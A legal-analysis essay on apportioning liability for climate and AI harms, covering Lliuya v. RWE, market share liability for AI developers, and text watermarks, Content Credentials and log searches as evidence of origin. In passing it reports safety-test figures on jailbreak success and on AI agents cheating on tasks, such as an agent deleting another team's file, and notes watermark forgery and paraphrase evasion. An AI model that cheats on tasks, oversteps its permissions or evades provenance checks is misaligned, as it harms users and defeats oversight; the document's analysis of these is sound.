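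Saúl Luciano Lliuya is a farmer and mountain guide who owns part of a house in Huaraz, Peru, a city below a glacial mountain lake called Palcacocha. In 1941 the lake burst through its natural dam and killed several thousand people. It held just under 4 million cubic meters of water in 2003 and 17.4 million in February 2016. Lliuya argued that climate change was melting the glacier, filling the lake, and making it more likely that falling ice or rock would send a flood wave down to his house.

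In 2015 he sued RWE, a German energy company, for its share of the cost of flood protection. Using Richard Heede's study of major emitters, he put RWE's share of the world's industrial carbon dioxide emissions at 0.47%, and lowered this to 0.38% in 2025. He originally asked for €17,000 toward flood defenses, according to Jusoor Post's *German court sets climate precedent but rejects Peruvian farmer's claim*. At 0.47%, that implies a project costing about €3.6 million. He also asked for half of what he had spent reinforcing his house. As a fallback, he wanted RWE to remove 81,780 cubic meters of water from the lake, 0.47% of its volume.

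RWE objected that Lliuya's own stake was too small to justify a lawsuit. €17,000 divided among the roughly 50,000 residents of Huaraz comes to 34 cents each.

The trial court in Essen dismissed the case in 2016. It reasoned that the flood danger would still exist without RWE's emissions, and that everyone's emissions had mixed and could not be separated. The higher regional court, Oberlandesgericht Hamm (2025), also ruled against Lliuya on May 28, 2025, but rejected this reasoning. It first concluded that he would have a claim if his allegations were true.

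The claim rested on section 1004 of the German Civil Code, which lets owners demand that someone who interferes with their property remove or prevent the interference. Such a claim does not require fault and is separate from a claim for damages. RWE argued that the climate is too complex to trace a flood to one emitter. The court compared the alleged danger with the danger that would exist if RWE had emitted nothing. On Lliuya's account, the glacier would have melted less and the danger would have been smaller, so RWE's emissions were a necessary condition of the danger in its present form.

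This reasoning works because a danger can be greater or smaller. It would be harder to apply after a flood had destroyed the house, since a slightly smaller flood might have destroyed it too. The court also did not ask whether another company would have burned the coal if RWE had not. If it had treated RWE as replaceable, it could have found the company's contribution to be much smaller.

RWE's contribution also had to be foreseeable and significant. The court held that from the mid-1960s onward, a large energy producer could have foreseen the warming. It judged significance by comparing RWE with other emitters. RWE ranked 23rd of 81 on Heede's list, and its 0.38% was a little over a tenth of the largest emitter's share. The court also answered the fear that everybody could sue everybody by comparing RWE with individuals. RWE emitted about 164 million tons of carbon dioxide in 2013, roughly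 16 million times as much as the average German.

The share RWE would have had to pay is less clear. The court calculated that 0.38% of industrial emissions was about 0.24% of all carbon dioxide emissions. For a €3.6 million project, those shares come to about €13,700 and €8,700. Because the claim failed, the court never had to choose between them.

RWE argued that its plants had permits and that a state would contradict itself by allowing emissions and then imposing liability for them. The court replied that section 1004 concerns the effect on the owner, who does not have to accept the destruction of a house just because the activity that caused it was lawful. Lliuya was also not asking RWE to stop emitting. German neighbors must tolerate some ordinary local pollution, but the court refused to extend that duty to a man in Peru who had no realistic chance to challenge the permits.

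RWE relied mainly on a 1987 case in which Germany's highest civil court ruled against a forest owner whose trees were dying from acid rain. The Hamm judges pointed out that he had sued the governments that allowed the pollution, and that the damage depended on where the wind carried the pollutants. Carbon dioxide mixes throughout the atmosphere, so RWE's emissions do not need to be traced to Peru. This resembles the commingled product theory for gasoline, but carbon dioxide mixes much more thoroughly in the atmosphere than the gasoline did in Suffolk County's storage tanks.

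### Why the claim failed

Lliuya still had to prove a concrete threat to his own house. The court looked at most 30 years ahead, because the lake had changed so much every few decades that longer forecasts would be unreliable. German flood planners plan for floods expected once in 100 years, but the judges thought a claim against a private company required a more immediate danger.

The court's experts put the probability of a flood reaching the property at 1% over 30 years, according to RWE's *Hamm Higher Regional Court rejects Peruvian plaintiff's appeal as unfounded* (2025). Lliuya's expert thought they should have allowed for thawing permafrost, which weakens the rock above the lake. Baker McKenzie's *Germany milestone decision gives a tailwind to climate lawsuits against companies* (2025) reports that this "climate factor" would have raised the probability to 10% or even 20%, but the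 judges followed the court's experts.

The court therefore never examined how much RWE's emissions had contributed to the glacier's melting. Its favorable reasoning about liability was an obiter dictum, a remark that the decision did not depend on, so it does not bind other courts, as Morgan Lewis' *A German Court Goes Green* (2025) notes. The claim was worth only €17,000. The case still took almost ten years and included a visit to Peru and a two-day hearing of experts, according to EAPIL's *The Regional Court of Hamm Rules on Saul Luciano Lliuya v. RWE* (2025).

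### From one company's emissions to a sum of money

A month before the Hamm ruling, Callahan and Mankin (2025), in *Carbon majors and the scientific case for climate liability*, set out a way to estimate how much damage one company's emissions had caused through extreme heat. The calculation has four steps:

1. Add up the company's emissions, including those from customers who burned the fuel it sold. The figures come from Carbon Majors, a database that the UK nonprofit InfluenceMap runs.
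2. Use a climate model to simulate the world with and without those emissions. The researchers repeat this many times, because nobody knows exactly how strongly the climate responds.
3. Work out how much hotter the company made the hottest days of the year in each region.
4. Use past data on heat and economic growth to estimate what the extra heat cost, then add up the losses across regions and years.

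Suppose a company made the hottest days in one region 0.02°C hotter, and each extra degree reduces the region's output by 1%. The company then reduced output by 0.02%, or $100 million if the region produces $500 billion a year.

Axios' *New science on climate harms could boost litigation* (2025) reports an estimated $28 trillion in losses from 111 companies between 1991 and 2020. Five companies (Saudi Aramco, Gazprom, Chevron, ExxonMobil and BP) accounted for $9 trillion of that total, according to Dartmouth's *Science lays out framework to assess climate liability of fossil fuel majors* (2025). The estimate for Chevron alone ranged from $791 billion to $3.6 trillion.

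The upper figure for Chevron is more than four times the lower one, so a court would still have to decide where in that range to set damages. The method also covers only extreme heat. Dartmouth says the method would not readily apply to Hurricane Helene's flooding in North Carolina, and it would not have measured Lliuya's flood risk either. Lliuya relied on a separate study that attributed about 95% of the warming around Huaraz to human activity.

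Courts would also have to decide who is responsible for which emissions. The same ton of carbon dioxide could count against the company that mined the coal, the power company that burned it or the customers who used the electricity. If courts charged each of them in full, they would collect for the same damage several times.

The simulation also removes Chevron's emissions without letting rivals replace the oil it sold, so the estimate could be far above Chevron's but-for contribution.

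Callahan and Mankin argue that science is no longer an obstacle to bringing these claims to court. That seems right for the link between a large emitter and additional heat, but Mankin conceded that the future of the cases was uncertain. No climate suit had led to liability damages by May 2025, when Insurance Journal published *Scientists Tally Oil Majors’ Climate Damage With Eye to Legal Liability*.

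### What AI harms lack

Climate scientists can add up emissions because a ton of carbon dioxide has much the same effect whoever releases it. A thousand false articles from one model can do far more harm than a thousand from another, since one set might reach ten million readers and convince many of them while nobody reads the other. A developer's share of the articles, words or sales therefore would not necessarily match its share of the harm.

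The second step also depends on physics. A climate model can estimate how much cooler the world would be without one company's emissions, and scientists can test the model against measured temperatures. To estimate what would have happened without one AI model, someone would have to predict what its users would have done instead, what readers would have seen and whether they would have believed it. No similarly well-tested model exists for making those predictions.

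Economists might have more success with the last step. Researchers estimate the cost of heat using statistics, and they can also look for statistical links between AI use and jobs or wages. But even a good estimate of the total loss would not show which developer's model caused it.

Heede could reconstruct emissions back to 1854 because companies left records of the coal, oil and gas they produced. Much of the equivalent evidence for AI is in private logs that a provider may delete, and open-weight models may leave none.

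### The EU's new product liability rules

The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive applies to products put on the market after December 9, 2026. It expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. A manufacturer is liable for harm from a defect even if it took reasonable care. The Directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, an exemption that could cover some open-weight models.

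Claimants still have to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link, but Article 10 makes this easier. A court presumes the link if the claimant has proved that the product was defective and the damage is of a kind that such a defect typically causes. It can also presume the link if the claimant shows that it is likely but technical or scientific complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove, even after the company has disclosed evidence. The company can rebut either presumption.

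These presumptions would help a patient who knows which AI system recommended a dangerous dose but cannot explain why it did. They would do little for the victims of a cyberattack if the attacker could have used any of five models. If each model is equally likely, a 20% chance is too low to make a causal link likely, and proving that one of the models was defective would not show that the attacker used it.

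Under the Directive, a victim who cannot identify a responsible business in the EU, such as the manufacturer or importer, can ask the distributor to name one. The distributor becomes liable if it does not name such a business, or its own supplier, within a month. This rule helps somebody who knows which product injured her and where it came from, but not who made it. The cyberattack victims do not know which product the attacker used, so they have no distributor to ask.

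The Directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damage to property unless it is used only for professional purposes, and the loss of data that is not used professionally. It does not cover purely economic loss, so someone who lost a job to AI could not claim lost wages under it.

Misinformation could cause an injury that the Directive covers, such as the patient's heart attack, but the Directive's preamble states that information is not a product. In 2021, under the previous directive, the EU's Court of Justice similarly held that inaccurate advice did not make a newspaper a defective product, after the paper told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. A person who gets dangerous advice directly from a chatbot may have a better argument, because the chatbot is software and its design could be defective. Someone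 who reads the same advice in an article that a stranger made with AI is in a position closer to that of the newspaper's reader.

The Directive leaves national negligence law in place, and in the Netherlands that law could matter more to the cyberattack victims than any of the new presumptions. If they could prove that all five developers had been careless and that each model could have carried out the attack, the reasoning in the DES case might let them recover their full damages from one developer.

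## Whether AI models meet the conditions for market share liability

Lior (2024), in *Holding AI Accountable*, argues that market share liability would suit cases where nobody knows which company's AI caused the harm. A few giant companies, most of them American, dominate the industry, and their algorithms are similar. Some injuries may also take years to appear, as the DES cancers did. Lior's examples are AI-assisted gene editing and certain uses of facial recognition. The rule would also encourage companies to track the AI products they release. That seems right, since a company needs records to clear itself or to prove a smaller share.

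The point about delay is weaker, because delay alone does not make a product's maker untraceable. DES was hard to trace because brands were interchangeable and records were lost. A gene therapy patient would have a detailed hospital file, which might well include the software's name.

Lior bases the moral case for market share liability on the idea that companies share responsibility for a flawed product when they learn from one another's experience and follow the same safety standards. Mosk rejected almost the same idea in *Sindell*, finding that copying rivals and following common standards did not make a drug company liable for another company's pills. Market share liability instead makes a company pay because its own product may have caused the harm.

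The industry is also less concentrated than Ramakrishnan's list of five leading developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI) suggests. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) mentions a single public leaderboard with over 2,000 models. Most of those probably have few users, but somebody who wants to produce false articles in bulk can choose an obscure model as easily as a famous one.

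### Blame along a chain, blame among rivals

Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, proposes dividing responsibility differently, across five layers in the life of an AI system: choosing the goal that training will optimize, training the model, deploying it, prompting it, and watching for harm afterward. A court would ask what each party chose at its layer, whether that choice foreseeably caused the harm, and what share the party should bear. The more specifically a party intended the harmful output, the more it would owe. Hilbert compares a language model to a die with an astronomical number of sides, which the developer weights without choosing how any particular roll lands.

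These layers divide blame among people who worked on or used the same system and so all had some part in the result, whereas among rival developers, perhaps only one had any part in it.

Suppose a patient loses $100,000 after following a dangerous answer from a health company's chatbot. A jury assigns 50% of the fault to the model's developer, 30% to the health company and 20% to the patient, who ignored a warning. The company then turns out to have switched between two developers' models without recording which one answered. If there is a 60% chance that the first developer's model answered, and both developers were equally careless, proportional liability would split the developers' $50,000 share into $30,000 for the first and $20,000 for the second. Hilbert's method helps a jury judge how much fault each party's conduct deserves, but it cannot supply the probability that a particular model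 gave the answer.

### How alike the answers are

For many tasks, AI models are clearly fungible in the sense that users can substitute one for another. Someone who wants a slogan or a fake news story can get it from any of several models.

There is also some evidence that the outputs of different AI models are hard to tell apart. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) used software to compare the meaning of more than 70 models' answers to 100 open-ended prompts. The average similarity between pairs of different models ranged from 71% to 82%. When asked to describe a range of iPhone cases, models from DeepSeek and OpenAI used several of the same phrases.

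Much of that similarity comes from answering the same question. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) found in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that answers to the same prompt typically had a similarity of 70% to 72% even when they gave different ideas. The shared question does not explain all of it, because pairs of answers in the original study exceeded 80% similarity two to three times as often as the pairs with different ideas. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for metaphors about time, about 80% of the 750 answers compared it to a river.

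The models also tend to make the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. More accurate models agreed more often, even when they came from different companies. On questions about Colombian law, models that answered wrongly picked the same wrong option 87% of the time, according to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026). *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini correlate at 0.74 to 0.82. Human forecasters' errors typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3.

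This supports part of Lior's argument. If five chatbots would all recommend the same wrong dose, no one can tell from the mistake which one the patient consulted.

When models agree, replacing one with another is also less likely to change the outcome. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers that each picked a model at random to rank applicants and then interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, whereas unrelated rankings would have left out only 0.3%. Some of this agreement is legitimate, because a poorly qualified applicant should rank low everywhere. But a good applicant whom one model wrongly rejected might have fared little better if that employer had used a different model.

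### The same mistakes at different rates

For dividing damages, the most important meaning of "fungible" is that products carry equal risk. Two models can share mistakes without being equally risky. Suppose model X gives dangerous answers to 20 of 1,000 medical questions, and model Y gives the same 20 dangerous answers and 60 more. The models agree whenever both are wrong, but Y gives four times as many dangerous answers.

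A formula in Gorbett, Shaham and Jana's *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) separates the two things. If two models have error rates p₁ and p₂, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, the rate at which both are wrong is:

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is the overlap that would occur by chance. For X and Y it is 2% × 8%, or 0.16%. X and Y are both wrong on the same 2% of questions, so the other 1.84% comes from correlation. ρ is therefore about 0.48, the highest value possible with these error rates. A court dividing damages needs the error rates themselves, p₁ and p₂. The correlation may help explain why the plaintiff cannot tell the models apart, but it does not show how much each developer should pay.

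Error rates can differ greatly between models. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the security startup Gray Swan launched in December 2026, includes a November contest in which people tried to break the safeguards of 24 models. They succeeded in 0.3% of attempts against the strongest model, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra, and 11.4% against the weakest, Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, a 38-fold difference. North Dakota's Supreme Court rejected a market share claim over brakes whose asbestos content varied much less.

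Another of Gray Swan's tests measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage and deleted a file that another team was still using. Cheating rates ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs and its Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. Because Google's models differ this much, a court would have to know how much people used each one at the time of the harm.

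These tests do not measure injuries, and their results depend on the tasks. When the UK's AI Security Institute gave hacking exercises to five models from OpenAI and Anthropic, the cheating rates ranged only from 7.8% to 14.1%, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Still, courts can hardly assume that AI models are equally risky when other tests designed to compare them show large gaps.

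### Weighting the shares by risk

Rostron's proposal to multiply each maker's sales by the risk of its product would answer this objection if someone could measure the risks. Suppose three developers, Maple, Oak and Pine, account for 60%, 30% and 10% of use, and 1%, 2% and 8% of their outputs, respectively, are harmful. Multiplying these figures gives weights of 60, 60 and 80, so Maple and Oak would each bear 30% of the liability and Pine, the smallest developer, would bear 40%.

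The table divides $1 million in damages and then changes one rate at a time.

| Basis for the shares | Maple pays | Oak pays | Pine pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use alone | $600,000 | $300,000 | $100,000 |
| Use and rates of 1%, 2% and 8% | $300,000 | $300,000 | $400,000 |
| Same, but Pine's rate is 4% | $375,000 | $375,000 | $250,000 |
| Same, but Maple's rate is 2% | $462,000 | $231,000 | $308,000 |

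Pine can reduce its payment by making its model safer, which it could not do if payments depended only on how much each model was used. This answers the Missouri court's objection that market share liability gives companies little reason to improve their products.

But the results are very sensitive to Maple's rate, because a small change in a low rate is proportionally large. Raising the rate by one percentage point adds $162,000 to what Maple owes. Low rates are also hard to measure precisely. If a tester gets 10 harmful outputs from 1,000 prompts, the true rate could plausibly be between 0.5% and 1.8%, and Maple's payment between about $176,000 and $435,000. Testing 100,000 prompts would narrow the payment range to roughly $290,000 to $310,000.

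The choice of test would change how much each company pays, and running more prompts would not settle that choice. If GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon were used equally, Google would pay 91% of the damages based on Gray Swan's rates for cheating (0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon). It would pay 80% based on the rates for failed safeguards against chemical weapons requests (1.4% and 5.7%), and 68% based on those for biological weapons (2.9% and 6.2%). None of these tests would suit a claim about false medical articles, so the parties would probably need a new one, and each side's experts would have reason to design it differently.

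### What to count

In the DES cases, courts could measure market share by counting pills. For AI companies, they could use the number of users, the amount of text the models produce, or revenue, and the choice could affect what each company owes as much as the risk rates do. Suppose Maple's 60%, Oak's 30% and Pine's 10% are shares of users. Most of Maple's users ask a few short questions, while Pine's customers run its cheap model all day to produce articles. The table shows how other measures might change what Pine owes.

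| Measure | Maple | Oak | Pine | Pine pays after risk weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 60% | 30% | 10% | $400,000 |
| Text produced | 30% | 30% | 40% | $780,000 |
| Revenue | 50% | 45% | 5% | $222,000 |

The measure of market share has to use the same unit as the risk rate. If 8% of Pine's outputs are harmful, a court should multiply that rate by the number of outputs, not by users or dollars. Hilbert cites OpenAI's estimates that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users and 0.01% of its messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 900 million users and more than 20 billion messages, that is about 630,000 people and 2 million messages a week. The rate per user is seven times the rate per message, so comparing one company's user rate with another's message rate would be meaningless.

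Revenue is probably the worst measure because it can leave out free use. Tokens, the fragments of words that language models process, are a better measure of output, but they count a page of code the same as a page of medical advice. For a false medical article, the closest equivalent to Mosk's DES market would be the health articles that each model wrote in the relevant period. A provider might be able to estimate this from its logs, but a plaintiff would need the provider's help.

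### Private copies of open-weight models

When people run open-weight models on their own computers, the developer has no billing records or message counts to measure how much the models are used. Download counts are a poor substitute because one copy might sit unused while another is used to write a million articles, and people can pass copies on.

Leaving these models out would overcharge everyone else. Suppose the original shares of 60%, 30% and 10% are correct for the output of online services, but private copies produce a quarter of all output. Maple's true share is then 45%. A court that ignored private copies and divided the $1 million by output alone would charge Maple $600,000 instead of $450,000.

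With risk weighting, the missing quarter could matter even more. If 8% of the private copies' output is harmful, the same rate as Pine's, they account for 57% of the total risk. Maple, Oak and Pine together would owe about $429,000 under California's rule, and the plaintiff would lose the rest unless someone was held liable for the private copies. If the rate is 1%, the private copies account for only 14% of the risk. Testers can measure an open-weight model as its developer released it, but not every version that people have since altered.

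The obvious candidate to pay this share is the original developer, which is often a well-known company. Unlike with a DES maker that went out of business, a court knows who the developer is but not how much people used its product. But if someone else removed the model's safeguards, Hilbert would assign less responsibility to the developer and more to the people who deploy or use the altered version. This is fair to the developer, but those people may be anonymous, and a plaintiff who cannot tell which model harmed her is unlikely to find them.

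### Whether every developer was at fault

Market share liability also requires every company that pays damages to have been at fault, but AI developers take different precautions. A harmful output does not prove carelessness, since Gray Swan's contestants sometimes got past even the strongest model's safeguards and negligence law requires only reasonable care.

Suppose reasonable care would have brought every developer's rate down to 1%. Maple has met its duty and owes nothing, although its model probably produced 30% of the harm. Reasonable care would have prevented half of Oak's harmful outputs and seven-eighths of Pine's, so Oak should pay $150,000 and Pine $350,000. The plaintiff bears the other $500,000 because no carelessness caused it. New York's highest court said the damages in the handgun case lacked this kind of adjustment.

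Somebody would have to justify the 1% figure. A court might use the safest competing model as a benchmark, but that model may be safe partly because it refuses many legitimate requests, and the law does not require every company to match the most cautious one.

To make fault easier to prove, Ramakrishnan suggests that courts let a plaintiff reach the jury without further evidence of carelessness when a model behaves in a way that closely resembles an intentional wrong or clearly violates legitimate expectations of safety. If an AI agent defrauds a customer, for example, the jury could infer that its developer was careless. This might work even with several possible developers, as long as the behavior would be unacceptable from any of their models. It would help less when the harm comes from a false article that somebody deliberately requested, because the question then is whether the developer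 should have made the model refuse.

Hilbert supports presuming that a system was defective if it caused a foreseeable kind of harm. The company could rebut the presumption by showing that it took adequate care and that no reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. Applied to a group of developers, the presumption would let careful ones avoid liability without proving that their model was not the source. The plaintiff would still have to show that each remaining developer's model could have caused the harm.

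### K.G.M. v. Meta: a user who knew the products

Someone who knows which products she used may not need market share liability. In *K.G.M. v. Meta*, a 20-year-old woman said she had become addicted to social media as a child and that it had worsened her mental health. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found that negligence by Meta, which owns Instagram, and by Google's YouTube was a substantial factor in harming her.

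The jury set her damages at $3 million and assigned 70% of the responsibility to Meta and 30% to Google, as Fox Business' *Jury finds Meta, Google liable in landmark social media addiction trial* reports. Meta owed $2.1 million and Google $900,000, and the jury then doubled both amounts with punitive damages, for a total of $6 million.

TikTok and Snap, the company behind Snapchat, had settled before the trial. On the *Verdict Form*, jurors had to divide 100% of the responsibility between Meta and YouTube, even if they thought TikTok had done half the damage. Meta's 70% is therefore its responsibility compared with YouTube's, rather than its share of everything that might have harmed her.

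In June, the trial judge refused to order a new trial, and Meta and YouTube filed notices of appeal in July, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). During the trial, the companies had repeatedly raised Section 230, a federal law that shields platforms from liability for what other people post. The plaintiff's lawyers had focused on design features such as autoplay. Hilbert explains that the judge held that the law protects decisions about publishing content but not decisions about product design.

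This was a case of mixed contribution, and the plaintiff could name the contributors. The jurors could consider how each platform had affected her, so they did not need to know Meta's share of all social media use. A platform she had never joined would not have been liable to her, regardless of its size.

People who sue over their own conversations with a chatbot can also often identify the product, because their accounts show which one they used and what it wrote. Hilbert counts dozens of lawsuits that link AI to psychotic breakdowns and suicides. These plaintiffs still have to prove that the chatbot caused the harm, and the company may blame something else in their lives. The heart patient has no such account records, because somebody else used a model to produce the false articles, and the articles may not show which model it was.

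## Watermarks, signed metadata and provider logs as evidence of origin

Some AI companies now put a hidden mark, called a watermark, in the text their models write. If the false articles about the heart patient's medicine carried watermarks, he might be able to find out which companies' models wrote them. Watermarking is one kind of provenance tool, a technique for showing which system produced a piece of content. Companies can also attach signed records to files or search their own logs for a matching output.

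### How a text watermark works

A language model writes one token at a time and often has several good choices for the next one. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, used that freedom to leave a pattern in the text. With a secret key, the method works like this:

1. Software combines the key with the previous token to produce a random-looking number.
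2. It uses that number to sort the whole vocabulary into a green list and a red list. The lists change at every step, but anyone with the key can work them out again.
3. It makes the green tokens somewhat more likely, and the model picks one. If only one token makes sense, such as "Obama" after "Barack", the model will almost always pick it, whichever list it is on.
4. To check a text later, a detector uses the key to rebuild the lists and counts the green tokens. It needs neither the model nor the user's prompt.

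Unmarked text contains green tokens only by chance. The standard test measures how far the count exceeds what chance would produce:

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1−γ))

G is the number of green tokens, T is the total number of tokens, and γ is the share that would be green by chance. Suppose a passage has 200 tokens, a quarter of the vocabulary is green at each step, and the detector counts 80 green tokens. Chance would produce about 50, with a standard deviation of √37.5, or about 6.1. The count is 30 higher than that, so z is about 4.9. Only about two in a million unmarked passages of this length would contain 80 or more green tokens.

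Kirchenbauer and colleagues counted a text as marked if its z-score was above 4, which gives about three false alarms per 100,000 unmarked texts. With half the vocabulary green, they detected 98.4% of about 500 marked 200-token passages. Most of the misses were predictable passages, including near-copies of human writing that the model had memorized. Repetition can cause extra false alarms, because a phrase that happens to end in a green token adds to the score each time it appears. The detector can avoid this by counting each phrase once.

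A low false match rate can still produce many false matches in a large search. Suppose an investigator scans 10 million human-written articles and 1,000 marked ones. At the 2023 rates, the detector would flag 984 of the marked articles and 300 of the human ones, so 23% of its matches would be false. Requiring a z-score above 5 would cut the false matches to about three, but the detector would miss more short texts. Checking one article against five companies' keys also raises the chance of a false match, to about 15 in 100,000.

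Mixing watermarked text with other writing weakens the evidence. If a blogger copies half of the 200-token passage and adds 100 tokens of their own, the new text has about 65 green tokens, and z falls to 2.4. If the new text is five times as long and half of it is still copied, z is about 5.5. A long false article is therefore much better evidence of origin than a short social media post.

### How SynthID-Text differs

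Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text uses what *Watermark Claims Under Test* (Desyatirikov, 2026) describes as a keyed tournament, rather than favoring a green list. The software draws several candidate words from the model's usual probabilities, then uses the key and the last few tokens to give each candidate a random score. It compares the candidates in pairs, and the one with the higher score advances.

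Suppose the draw is "overcast", "gray", "gray" and "cloudy". "Overcast" might beat the first "gray", "cloudy" might beat the second, and "cloudy" might then win the final. If different words came before, the scores would differ and "gray" might win. Over many contexts, each word appears about as often as it would without the watermark. The detector recalculates the scores of the words in a text and checks whether they are unusually high.

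The watermarking method in Google DeepMind's 2024 paper has two modes, according to Nature Asia's summary. One makes the watermark stronger but lowers text quality somewhat, and the other preserves quality. The researchers tested the second mode on about 20 million answers in live chats with Google's Gemini. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) explains that they found no statistically significant difference in how often users gave marked and unmarked answers a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

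That trial measured whether users liked watermarked text as much as unmarked text. It did not measure how often the detector attributes text to the wrong company, or whether the watermark remains detectable after users edit and publish an answer. In separate detection tests on publicly available models, SynthID-Text did better than earlier methods. Google DeepMind (2024) cautioned that SynthID "isn't a silver bullet".

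Anthropic uses a version of SynthID-Text for its Claude models. Anthropic's key can help show that Claude probably wrote part of a text, but not whether another company's model did, because each company has its own key. The mark contains nothing about the user, their organization or the conversation. A match therefore identifies the company, but probably not the particular model. That could matter if a court weights shares of liability by risk, since one company's models can differ greatly in risk.

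Anthropic also explains that factual passages carry less of the watermark because the model has fewer acceptable words to choose from. This could make false medical articles harder to trace than fiction, though inventing facts allows more choice of words than reporting them.

American judges often ask about a technique's error rate before letting an expert rely on it. Anthropic's public explanations don't include a rate for false alarms or missed text. The figures from 2023 come from a different method and a much older model, so Anthropic would have to supply its own error rates or let an expert measure them.

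### Testing for a mark without the key

Desyatirikov's audit of Claude suggests that a plaintiff's expert would find it difficult to test a defendant's model from outside, without relying on the defendant, even when the company has announced that it uses a watermark.

A published watermark test prompts a model to copy a string of digits and then choose one of four words, such as fruit names. If the model has a watermark, its choice should shift with the digits just before it. The test detected SynthID-Text on a small open model but detected no watermark in ten setups on Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic says is marked. One possible reason, found in experiments on the small model, is that SynthID-Text doesn't mark a choice when the text just before it has already appeared. If the software also counts text in the prompt, copying the digits from the prompt turns off the watermark for the choice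 being tested.

Desyatirikov then had Claude assemble a 40-digit number itself. The probability of Fable's preferred word varied by 57 percentage points depending on the digits, compared with 7 and 12 points for two other Claude models that Anthropic listed as unmarked at the time. But Fable refused 44% of the requests, and more often for some digits than others, so the result was inconclusive under the rules set in advance. An unmarked open model also showed a shift of 59 points. Anthropic later marked the other two Claude models, and one of them then showed a shift as large as Fable's. This makes a watermark the more likely explanation, but reaching that conclusion took thousands of requests, and the result doesn't show who wrote a particular article.

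A party with the watermark key can check a text's origin much more easily than one without it. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* says that its text detector is in private preview, open to groups such as regulators, law enforcement, fact-checkers and independent researchers. Injured readers are not among the groups listed, but one might persuade a fact-checker to test an article before deciding whom to sue.

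### When a mark blames the wrong developer

Even a correct watermark match can mislead about where a falsehood came from. If somebody writes a false article in Hungarian and has Claude translate it into English, the translation carries Claude's watermark because Claude chose every word, but a person invented the falsehood. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) makes a similar point about press releases that people draft and then ask Claude to clean up or translate. The risk is small when Claude only does light proofreading, since Anthropic says a handful of corrections may be too few to detect.

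A journalist's article may also carry the watermark because it quotes a long passage by Claude to refute it, as Campus Technology's *Anthropic Adding Invisible Watermarks to Claude-Generated Text* (2026) notes. Testing the quoted passage and the journalist's own words separately would usually show that the watermark comes from the quotation.

Someone could also forge a mark. *An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* (2025) notes that attackers can reverse-engineer some watermarks and put false ones in other text. In 2024, Jovanović, Staab and Vechev reported that such attacks cost less than $50 and succeeded over 80% of the time on average. They tested older methods, so the result does not show that anyone can forge Claude's mark.

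Forgery is a bigger concern than chance matches for a court dividing damages. Chance matches are rare and spread across all developers, while a forger can make thousands of articles appear to come from one developer. The accused developer could search its logs for the articles, which should appear there if its service generated them and the company kept the records.

### Content Credentials

Watermarks are part of the content itself, while Content Credentials are records attached to a file under an open standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). An image generator that uses the standard records what it did to make a picture, along with a digital fingerprint of the picture. It then signs the record with a private key, and a certificate shows whose key it is. Anyone with suitable software can check the signature and recalculate the fingerprint. If somebody has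 changed the picture without adding a new record, the recalculated fingerprint will not match the recorded one.

A credential can give more detail than a watermark, such as the system's name and the time, and it is hard to forge without the company's private key. Like a watermark, though, it may show only that a system processed the file. If a user asks Claude to convert the format of a fake photograph made by another company's model, the new file can carry Claude's credential.

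The main weakness of credentials is that they are easy to lose. Anthropic warns that converting a file, saving it again or taking a screenshot can produce a copy without the credential. Social media makes this worse. In October 2025 *The Washington Post* uploaded an AI-generated video with Content Credentials to eight platforms, and only YouTube told users it wasn't real.

Companies can reduce the loss by using both tools. TechYes reports that OpenAI now adds Google's SynthID watermark to its images alongside C2PA credentials. That should make more images detectable after reposting, but a SynthID mark alone no longer shows that Google's model made the picture. The detector would also have to show which company applied the mark.

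Plain text copied from a web page has no credential, because credentials are attached to files. The heart patient's articles might have had credentials as document files, but the text he read would have had none.

### Searching a provider's logs

A company that runs its model as an online service can store the model's outputs and search them for text identical or very similar to a suspicious article. A match can identify the model version, the time and the account, which neither a text watermark nor a typical Content Credential does. It can also show what the user asked for. A developer may be more at fault if its model invented a medical falsehood than if the model wrote it for a user who wanted help with a novel.

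*Paraphrasing Evades Detectors of AI-Generated Text* (Krishna and colleagues, 2023) tested a search of this kind on 15 million stored outputs, some of which had been paraphrased. The search found 80% to 97% of the paraphrased versions and wrongly matched 1% of human-written texts. That false alarm rate is hundreds of times higher than the watermark test's, so a lawyer should compare the matching texts closely instead of relying on the software's score.

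Exact matches can mislead too. Models often give similar answers, so several companies' logs may contain the same short slogan. Somebody could also create a match after an article is published by pasting it into a chatbot and asking it to repeat the text. A match is convincing only if the model's output was logged before the text appeared elsewhere.

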